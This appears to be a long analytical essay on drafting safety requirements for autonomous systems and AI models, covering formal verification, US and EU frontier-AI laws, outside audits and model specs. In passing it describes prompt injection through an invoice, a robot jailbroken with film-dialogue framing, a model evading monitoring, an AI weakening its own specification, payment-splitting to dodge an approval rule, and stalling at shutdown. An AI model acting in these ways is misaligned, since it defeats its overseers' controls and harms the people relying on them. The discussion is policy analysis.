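Formal rules are easiest to write where people already follow detailed rules. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, point out that researchers have formalised rules for drivers and pilots and proved that some autonomous systems obey them. Nuclear and space applications vary more, so their regulators rely on general principles that they can apply to any new machine, which leaves fewer detailed rules to formalise. The guides from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation are more descriptive than prescriptive, and an engineer can't easily turn them into a specification.

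That generality is useful. Participants at workshops with the nuclear regulator pointed out that when a robot fails, a person may have to go back into the hazardous area. A principle about keeping people away from radiation covers this danger, but a formula about the robot's movements would not. Luckcuck and Farrell were drafting guidelines with the regulator to help developers build robots that are easier to verify.

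Fisher and colleagues accommodate both kinds of requirement by dividing an autonomous system into layers. The lowest layer reacts to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The layer above it contains the rules for normal operation. A layer of principles, comparable to a pilot's airmanship, takes over when no rule fits or when obeying one would do harm. For example, a drone that is about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary to come down on empty land if respecting the boundary would mean falling on a town.

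They also ask regulators to write down what is taken for granted when humans are licensed. Every airline pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and an experienced pilot is alarmed by a bad noise even without having heard it before. Examiners may not test either of these, so an engineer who translated only the written rules would leave both out.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for formal rules covers AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of safety-critical AI to provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

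- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the chance that it does not.

The AI model can remain a black box. It proposes an action, and a gatekeeper allows the action only if the verifier approves it.

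Their main argument is that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also cite bridge building. A quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers still add safety margins because they don't fully trust their models.

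A successful proof establishes a conditional statement:

If the surroundings behave in a way that world model W allows, then system S satisfies specification R.

The proof may give a probabilistic guarantee, such as at most one breach in a million hours. It does not show that W describes the real street, that R captures what people mean by safety, or that the machine on the street is the S in the proof. This last condition is similar to the claim in an air traffic safety case that all the evidence comes from the delivered version of the system.

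The British government's research agency ARIA is funding work on this idea through a £59 million programme that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original aim was to have AI manage physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA then dropped its plan to develop specialised AI models because it expected general ones to acquire the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, because AI had advanced faster than expected and the need there was more urgent (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

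ARIA's programme has so far described tools, mathematical models and studies, including models of pharmaceutical supply chains. In late 2025 its leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. This has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But ARIA has not reported a car or robot working among the public under a proof that it will not hurt them. ARIA's change of plan leaves the most ambitious part of the proposal untested, but it doesn't show that such a proof is impossible, because the stated reasons concern timing.

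### The model and the road

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects that part to fail, because proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing or about what a defective transistor would do. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

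Nora Ammann contributed to the 2024 proposal and now directs the ARIA programme. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is true as long as the temperature stays below 50. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't.

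A proof about a robotaxi's brakes could use the same method. It could show that the taxi stops in time at any deceleration between 3 and 8 m/s², without predicting how well the tyres grip. From 40 km/h with a delay of half a second, the taxi needs at most 26.1 metres to stop, so the guarantee covers a person 27 metres away. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the taxi would need 67 metres and the guarantee would no longer apply. The maker has to widen the range, keep the taxi off ice, or add a monitor that detects the loss of grip.

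Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, commented on Ammann's essay that it is "risible" to claim such models can be both sound and useful. He added that anyone who believed in the guarantee would not need a monitor. The second point is weak because the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks whether the condition still holds.

His first point is stronger for some subjects than for others. Engineers can measure the limits of braking, but biology is much harder. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people means simulating a whole human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, although this would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk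 *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the proposals would require "a thousand years of progress" in microbiology.

Ammann limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well, and excludes chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to such closed fields when they discuss feasibility, but to powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This complaint matters less in rules for a warehouse robot than in rules for a robot on a city street, because the warehouse operator controls who and what enters the building.

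Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, responded in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, instead of having to verify existing ones. Another participant accepted this for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once. But he or she argued that no one could prove the program will never send a harmless-looking request that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would need a description of every other system the program might affect.

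Dickson overstates the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues when he treats it as a promise of zero failures, because they also accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. He is right that even a perfect proof has to be matched to a particular machine, with its actual wiring and software. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has swapped the software, but Ammann accepts that the inspector must also be able to trust the hardware.

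### A pedestrian the taxi does not detect

Even a true model of the brakes does not help if the taxi fails to see the person in front of it. Suppose the maker of a robotaxi proves this rule for pedestrian crossings:

G ( detected → stops_before_crossing )

Suppose also that every assumption about the brakes and the road is correct. Let m be the chance that the taxi fails to detect a person on the crossing in time, and h the chance that it then hits that person. The chance of a collision in each encounter is

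(1 − m) × 0 + m × h = mh

The zero comes from the proof. Suppose m is 1 in 100,000 and h is 1 in 10, since most people the taxi fails to detect will jump clear or already be out of its path. The risk is then one in a million per encounter. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each meet 100 people a day has 36.5 million encounters a year.

| | Encounters a year | Chance of a collision in each | Collisions a year |
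|---|---|---|---|
| Person detected | 36,499,635 | 0 | 0 |
| Person missed | 365 | 1 in 10 | 36.5 |

The taxi complied with the rule in all of these collisions, because the rule applies only once the taxi has detected somebody. An investigator who checked the logs against the formula would find no violation.

The value of the proof depends on how dangerous the braking software was before. If it used to hit one detected person in 10 million, the proof prevents 3.65 collisions a year and reduces the total from about 40 to 36.5. If it used to hit one in 100,000, the proof prevents 365 collisions a year and reduces the total from about 400 to 36.5. Either way, further improvement has to come from better detection or from driving more slowly where detection is poor.

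Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Here each encounter is a step, and each missed person is an error in a model that assumed perfect detection. One taxi has 36,500 encounters a year, so the formula gives 0.99999 to the power of 36,500, or about 0.69. The maker can therefore promise only a 69 per cent chance that a given taxi goes a year without hitting anyone on a crossing. The actual chance in this example is higher, at 96 per cent, because the formula counts every miss as a failure, while nine in ten misses end harmlessly.

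A proof does not give the value of m, so the maker has to estimate it from realistic trials. The maker would need about 300,000 trials without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that m is below 1 in 100,000.

A better rule would require the taxi to stop before the crossing whenever somebody is on it, whether or not the taxi has detected them. Nobody can define in logic what a person looks like to a camera, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the safety of a whole vehicle can sometimes be formalised even when the correctness of its detector is too hard to define. The verifier would then need a model of the detector's errors and would produce a probability instead of a certainty. A regulator should still prefer this rule, because the 36.5 collisions would breach it.

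### Reasonable care

People mostly agree on what "person on the crossing" covers, though it is hard for a camera to recognise. They agree much less about "reasonable care". Sogokon and colleagues note that any interpretation of the phrase has to follow social norms, which may change. In a driving test, the examiner interprets it on the spot. A German overtaking rule forbids drivers moving into the left lane from endangering anyone behind them, and researchers who formalised the rule had to decide what "endanger" means.

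Any exact definition will misclassify some cases. Suppose a rule defines endangering as making the driver behind brake harder than 2 m/s². A car that makes a lorry brake at 1.9 m/s² on ice complies, even if the lorry skids. The rule also forbids causing braking of 2.1 m/s² on a dry, otherwise empty road, even when nobody is in danger.

Defenders of formal rules can reply that every test with a pass mark has this defect. UN Regulation 157 also had to define "preventable" in numbers. A formula at least lets critics see the choice, and a regulator can change one number when expectations change. A vague duty leaves the same choice to each maker's programmers, who may not publish it.

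The regulator also has to decide whether compliance with the formula is a complete defence or only a minimum requirement. If it is a complete defence, makers know in advance what they must do to avoid liability, but the lorry driver on the ice has no claim. If it is a minimum and the general duty still applies, a court can hold the car's maker responsible for the skid even though the car complied. The recorded data can then prove a breach of the formula but cannot clear the maker, so the formula does not settle every crash as promised. Unforeseen situations are common in driving, so the minimum is the safer choice.

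Some requirements are hard to define even roughly. Aviation rules sometimes refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and Sogokon and colleagues don't think such requirements can be formalised at present. Fisher and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a professional recommendation that autonomous systems have a "high level of transparency".

### Contradictions and loopholes

Regulators can rank conflicting rules, as the rulebook for nuTonomy's cars does, but only if somebody has foreseen the conflict. The same limit applies to rules in ordinary language, though formal notation makes it easier to search for conflicts in advance. Fisher and colleagues' layer of principles is meant to handle the conflicts that this search misses.

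A contradiction in the world model is more dangerous than one between rules, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Suppose one line of the model assumes that no vehicle exceeds 50 km/h, while another includes an ambulance travelling at 70 km/h. A verifier could then prove both that the taxi never hits anyone and that it always does. An inspector can check for this fault by using the verifier to try to prove an obviously false statement. If the proof succeeds, no other proof from that model can be relied on.

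A system can also obey a consistent rule and defeat its purpose. Fisher and colleagues imagine an automated air traffic controller that has to keep aircraft from coming into conflict. It can satisfy the rule perfectly by grounding every flight. They therefore want regulators to specify how busy a system must be, for instance with a maximum waiting time for take-off. In temporal logic, a requirement of this kind combines a deadline with a safety condition:

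F[0, T] arrived ∧ G safe

Requiring each aircraft to arrive within time T and be safe at every moment prevents a controller from grounding them all. But a controller that must clear each flight within 30 minutes could still delay every flight by 29 minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A measure that tracks safety well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a powerful system searches for ways to satisfy it. Ammann proposes a narrower rule that only prohibits dangerous states and doesn't try to describe everything people want. She also suggests using AI to search for surprising ways of complying, so that the drafters can close loopholes before the system finds them, though neither remedy can show that no loopholes remain.

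### Safety at a standstill

A rule with no loopholes may still be too strict to be practical. Suppose a taxi must never hit a pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian does. Someone a metre from the taxi's path who steps towards it at 2 m/s reaches it in half a second, before the brakes have begun to work. The taxi needs 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but only 0.9 metres from 5 km/h. To come close to meeting the rule, it would have to pass everyone on the pavement at about walking pace.

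The drafter can avoid this by assuming that people on the pavement will stay there unless they are near a crossing. Traffic then flows, but the guarantee no longer covers a child who runs into the road. Mobileye's RSS rules make similar assumptions about other road users. Sogokon and colleagues cite critics who object that these rules keep a car from causing accidents but not from being involved in them. The description is fair, but any rule that lets cars pass people at a useful speed must assume something about how those people will behave. Regulators should choose these assumptions as carefully as the formula, because the assumptions determine whom the guarantee fails to cover.

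Detection involves a similar trade-off. The maker in the crossing example could program its taxis to treat every doubtful shape as a person. Suppose this cuts misses to one in a million, and so reduces collisions from 36.5 a year to 3.65. Suppose it also makes the taxis stop needlessly at 1 in 50 empty crossings, up from 1 in 1,000. If each taxi passes 400 empty crossings a day, its needless stops increase from about one every two and a half days to eight a day. Some of those stops will surprise the driver behind, and a rule that mentions only pedestrians would not count the resulting collisions.

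### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, verifying even a small program took specialists so long that this alone was reason enough to avoid proofs. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and Ammann's plan of May 2026 relies on AI to reduce the work that proofs take.

Finding a proof is hard, but a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm that each step follows, so a regulator does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. ARIA expects this to make cheating harder than with ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those a tester thought of.

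Suppose specialists need 400 hours to write and review the specification for a robotaxi's braking software and 2,000 hours to prove that the software meets it (these figures are invented). If the maker updates the software ten times and proves each new version, the total is 20,400 hours, of which the specification accounts for 2 per cent. If AI reduces each proof to 20 hours of human work, the total falls to 600 hours, and the specification accounts for two-thirds. Proving every update then becomes practical, which weakens one of the main objections to formal rules for software that changes often.

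Getting the specification right becomes even more important because, in Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can help here too, by producing examples that the drafters did not expect. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help much more with proofs than with models and specifications, which he considered harder. Ammann is more hopeful, but she wants human experts to write the models with AI's help and to be able to audit the entire result.

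Her caution is sensible, because an AI system that writes the software, the rule and the proof could weaken the rule until the proof succeeds. In the crossing example, it could define "detected" as recognised by the camera with at least 99 per cent confidence. The checker would accept the proof, but the taxi could still drive on when the camera recognised a person with 98 per cent confidence.

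## Writing safety requirements for AI models and software agents

Nobody has written a formula that separates a safe general-purpose AI model from a dangerous one. A developer can test whether a model answers questions about viruses, but the score doesn't measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon. Legislators therefore have to decide who should define "safe" in terms that others can check, and how soon.

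In 2024, Schuett and colleagues proposed dividing the drafting of requirements for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, between statutes, agency regulations and voluntary standards. A drafter would first ask how specific a requirement can be, which depends on how well people understand the risk and whether they know what behaviour reduces it. The drafter would then look for the body best placed to add that detail, meaning one that knows the subject, can change the text quickly and has no interest in keeping it weak.

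They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023, and the answers varied widely. A duty to report information can already be specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Security belongs in the middle, because national security agencies know a great deal about preventing theft, but it is still unclear which attacks unique to AI will work.

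Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, even in voluntary standards. A model may not show everything it can do when a tester simply asks. The tester has to draw out its abilities with tools, better prompts or extra training, and the best method can differ between models. If a law prescribed one method, a dangerous model could pass because the method suited a different model.

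Schuett and colleagues advise beginning with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and writing more rules as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators would supervise closely. They would need the power to demand information and correct a company's practices, and might require a safety case before each release or even station staff in the developer's offices. The advice rests on the assumptions that officials can judge a company's practices more easily than they can devise them, and that the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that requirements can also move from detailed rules towards principles, as they did in American nuclear regulation. But the government's nuclear experts initially knew more than the industry, whereas in AI the companies know more than the government.

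### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

Three American states have since passed laws on frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Parts of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, take effect that same month, but its main duties start a year later.

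All three address "catastrophic risk", which they define almost identically as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping somebody make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

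The laws mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The laws do not set a danger threshold or require a particular safeguard. This is a management-based requirement, like the rule that American meat processors must write plans.

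The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. A company may decline to sign the code, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

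| Clause | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep risk acceptable (goal) | No | No | No | Yes, by criteria that the developer defines |
| Write and follow a framework (process) | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, and send it to the EU's AI Office |
| Obtain an outside check (process) | Optional; the developer describes what it does | Optional, as in California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
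| Report serious incidents by a deadline (mechanism) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three state laws shorten their reporting deadlines to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, but whether a developer must report at all depends on how the laws define an incident. If someone steals a model's weights, the theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that clause, a developer that discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model has nothing to report until someone is hurt or killed. The EU Code counts the theft itself as an incident and allows five days to report it.

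A model that escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone falls into the same gap, with one exception. The developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is again the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher.

The computing threshold has another weakness. It is easy to check, but it measures what went into a model and not what the model can do. Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and next year its developer finds a way to train an equally capable one with half as many. The new model needs 0.75 × 10²⁶ and falls outside the definition, though it is no less dangerous. The California Legislature foresaw this and told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definition every year.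 The EU uses a lower threshold and, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out in a comparison of nine frameworks, can also designate smaller models directly. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

The states followed part of the 2024 advice. Their reporting duties are fairly specific, and they let developers choose which tests to run. But Schuett and colleagues also wanted a principle that developers must satisfy and a regulator who can find that they have not. The states left out the principle. New York went furthest towards having such a regulator by creating a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

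### The duties that did not survive

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have written a principle into law. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before training a large model, they would also have had to build in the ability to shut it down promptly.

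The two duties would have complemented each other. An inspector could have tested the shutdown in advance without judging how dangerous the model was. But a working shutdown does not help if nobody notices that the model is misbehaving, or if the copy causing harm runs on someone else's computers, which the bill's definition of a shutdown did not cover. "Reasonable care" would have let a court consider precautions the legislators had not listed, such as better monitoring, though the developer would have learned only afterwards what the court expected.

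Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. According to CSIS, the shutdown duty was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it.

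New York also dropped a principle from its AI bill. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought the text close to California's. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the version passed in June imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

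Hochul's criticism of the wording was fair, since developers would have had to guess what "unreasonable risk" meant. A drafter can fix a vague duty by defining it or deleting it. The amended act deletes the prohibition, which makes the act clearer but less demanding.

### Who decides whether the safeguards are enough

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the main defect of current law is that it doesn't require a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them.

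The text of the state laws supports the first claim. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it writes the framework and may weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws can therefore penalise careful promises. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that outside experts have got to give usable instructions for a nerve agent, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release such a model, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. New York's law requires detail, which makes the second company's wording harder to defend, but it does not specify how cautious the detailed commitments must be.

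The claim is only partly true in Europe. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and a company that signs the code agrees not to proceed unless it finds those risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, but the AI Office can challenge them.

ARI wants the federal government to set binding standards, test models before release, and have a defined procedure for restricting dangerous ones. It calls this approach rules-based, but its conditions include "adequate safeguards", which is a principle. Its position is therefore closer to that of Schuett and colleagues than the labels suggest. Both want someone other than the developer to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and they differ mainly on how soon the government should set the standards for that judgement.

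Those who favour flexibility have good reasons not to hurry. A compulsory test could become obsolete within months and still take up the time of the people who know how to design a better one. Published frameworks also let legislators compare several companies' methods before requiring any of them. There is also a political argument, since CSIS finds that the most demanding bills have failed and modest ones resembling existing industry practice have become law. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 despite its compulsory audits.

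These arguments support leaving the choice of tests open, but not omitting a legal duty to make the risk acceptable. A developer could meet that duty with whatever tests it considered best, as long as it could convince the regulator.

Leaving out the duty has not prevented government intervention either. According to ARI, in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Developers in that position have less certainty than they would under a vague statute, where they would at least know what question officials will ask.

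### What outside checks cover

The Illinois audit is the first compulsory outside check in the United States, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York law have no equivalent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer then publishes the report with redactions. These conditions are stricter than those for New Zealand's private building certifiers, though the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

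The audit measures compliance with the statute, and therefore with the developer's own framework. If a company followed a weak framework, the auditor would have to report that it complied.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead assesses whether the developer's conclusion about risk is right, in reviews that are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR published its reviews of both versions. METR (2026) also published a review of a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk from models that automate research.

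In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

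A correct conclusion can also go out of date. Two companies can both report a low risk, one because its safeguards work and the other because its model is not yet capable of much harm. The second company's report will become wrong when it trains a more capable model, even if its procedures stay the same. A law could require developers to state how much their conclusion depends on each reason. This would take them little work, and the regulator would know what to watch.

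Redactions make it harder for anyone else to check a conclusion. All three state laws allow them to protect trade secrets and security, often for good reason. A developer can therefore publish an honest document that gives readers too favourable an impression. In its pilot study, METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions it pointed out. A law could require the same statement from auditors. Outside reviewers need the full text, as the Illinois auditors will have, but they also need permission to disagree with the framework itself.

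### An agent in someone else's business

The state laws place duties on the company that trains a model, but a software agent usually reaches its users through several other companies. Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A developer trained the underlying model, a software firm connected it to the bank and the accounts, and the furniture maker told it which bills to pay. The agent then sends $40,000 to a fraudster whose invoice contained hidden instructions for it.

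*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why existing regulation copes badly with AI agents. It examines British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the AI Act. These rules generally assume that a regulated business can foresee and control the risks of its activity. With an agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, and may recruit other agents to help. If a furniture maker uses an agent, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not the furniture trade, while the furniture maker knows the trade but not the model's weaknesses.

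A mechanism that requires a person to approve every payment may not ensure that the person reviews each one. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and the paper warns that people in this position may come to rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. The records would show the approval whether or not anyone had read the invoice.

Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but extend regulation to the other companies according to what each knows and can prevent. In the furniture maker's case, the developer might have to disclose that hidden instructions sometimes deceive the model. The software firm might have to cap payments to new recipients, and the furniture maker might have to set the amount. A cap works even if nobody can explain why the agent trusted the invoice. Microsoft helped fund the research, though the conclusions would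 add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

### Rules addressed to the model

Developers also write requirements for the model itself, which they use in training or include in its instructions. These requirements are not law, and a model does not always follow them, but developers face the same choice between goals and mechanisms when writing them.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the model should normally treat people's instructions as the best evidence of what they want. OpenAI kept firm limits and human oversight but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions do not cover, and it is looking for ways to teach them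 the reasons behind the principles.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 that gives more weight to fixed priorities. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and if it can complete a task only by getting round a rule, it must let the task fail. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

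The two approaches can lead the furniture maker's agent to the same behaviour for different reasons. Suppose a manager has to approve any payment above $10,000, the manager is on holiday, and a bill for $12,000 is due today. The agent could split it into two payments of $6,000. Under Microsoft's draft, it should recognise this as a way round the rule and leave the bill unpaid. Under OpenAI's values, it should infer that the company wants a person to look at large payments and that splitting the bill would defeat that purpose.

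The two approaches can fail in different ways. A model that reasons from values may wrongly conclude that the company would rather keep its supplier than wait for the manager. A model that follows rules may fail to treat splitting a bill as a way around a rule. It may also leave a hospital's oxygen bill unpaid because nobody wrote an exception for emergencies.

Shutdown suits a fixed rule because a tester can interrupt the model during a task and watch what it does. Testing whether the model "cares" would require far more situations. The shutdown rule still needs to define compliance, since a model that asks for ten seconds to save a file might be cooperating or stalling.

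### When judges read the same rule differently

*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, measured how far the meaning of such rules depends on the reader. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude. They took 5,000 situations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had five AI models judge whether the rules had been followed. In a second set-up, a single model judged using each of 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law. Courts, for example, may keep to the ordinary meaning of the words or ask what the rule was for.

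For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the situations. The models tended to read rules broadly, and changing the interpretive method could reverse a verdict. A company that uses one model to check another's compliance might therefore get a different compliance rate by switching judges, even if the rules and the behaviour stayed the same.

The figure may make individual judges seem less consistent than they are. If each of five judges independently departs from the usual reading 13 per cent of the time, and a single dissenter counts as disagreement, all five will agree only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But a developer that relies on one such judge still gets an unusual reading about one time in eight.

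The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all judges agree and rises as they split more evenly. For a yes-or-no verdict in which a share p of the judges answers yes, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A four-to-one split among five judges gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

They then tried two remedies. The first was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature amends an unclear statute. In one version, a model revised each rule after seeing examples on which the judges had disagreed. In another, they trained a model to rewrite rules and rewarded it when the judges disagreed less. The second remedy was to leave the rules unchanged and tell every judge to interpret them by the same method. Both remedies reduced entropy significantly.

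However, people can agree on how to apply a rule that is wrong. The rule "never discuss medicine" would produce little disagreement, but it would stop a model from telling a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. Rewarding a rewriting model only for agreement encourages rules of that kind. Anyone using the method should have people compare the old and new versions on cases where they know what answer they want. Using a fixed method of interpretation keeps the original words, but somebody has to choose the method, and that choice can decide the hard cases.

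The study is still useful to people who write rules for humans. They can give a proposed rule to several models and read the cases where the models disagree, much as a legislature could examine the conflicting formulas that language models produced from Virginia's driving code.

### A robot with a kettle

A rule is harder to interpret correctly when the answer depends on the physical surroundings. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a paper in *Science Robotics* by Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues, who argue that methods for making chatbots safe do not carry over to robots. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb in almost any conversation, but whether a robot can safely pour hot water depends on whether a mug or somebody's hand is under the spout.

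A written rule could forbid a robot from pouring anything hotter than 45 degrees when any part of a person is below the spout. But the next household might have a cat, or a child about to reach for the mug, which that rule wouldn't cover, and no one could finish a list of rules long enough for every kitchen. Older robots could often operate safely by stopping at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the dangers in the places they worked.

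Judgement alone is not safe either, because people can manipulate it. In one case cited in the paper, researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as film dialogue, despite the manufacturer's precautions.

Robey and colleagues therefore recommend clearer explicit rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training data that teaches the model when an action becomes dangerous. Penn Engineering does not report testing the three together, so the attacks are better evidence that existing safeguards fail than that this combination would work.

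For the kettle, a drafter could require the maker to test the robot's judgement in many kitchens and to build in limits that the AI model cannot change. The robot might have to keep the spout within a few centimetres of the cup, pour slowly, and stop if a separate sensor detects skin nearby. A limit on speed or distance does not depend on how the model interprets the scene, so it still works when someone has misled the model into treating the scene as part of a film.

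## Checking, enforcing and revising the requirement

A kettle robot whose motors cannot exceed a set speed will never pour too fast, whatever its AI model outputs. Under a law against fast pouring, the robot can still do it, and the law relies on somebody noticing afterwards and making the manufacturer pay. Researchers who study rules for groups of software agents call the first approach "regimentation" and the second "enforcement". *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies the distinction to buildings, where software agents increasingly control the heating.

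Punishment requires evidence of a breach, a company to hold responsible and a penalty large enough to deter. It comes too late to protect anyone the robot has already scalded, but it can enforce a vague duty, because a court can take months to decide what was reasonable. Blocking an action requires a rule that a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second. A badly written rule will block harmless actions, and there may be nobody present to overrule it.

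### Commands and physical states

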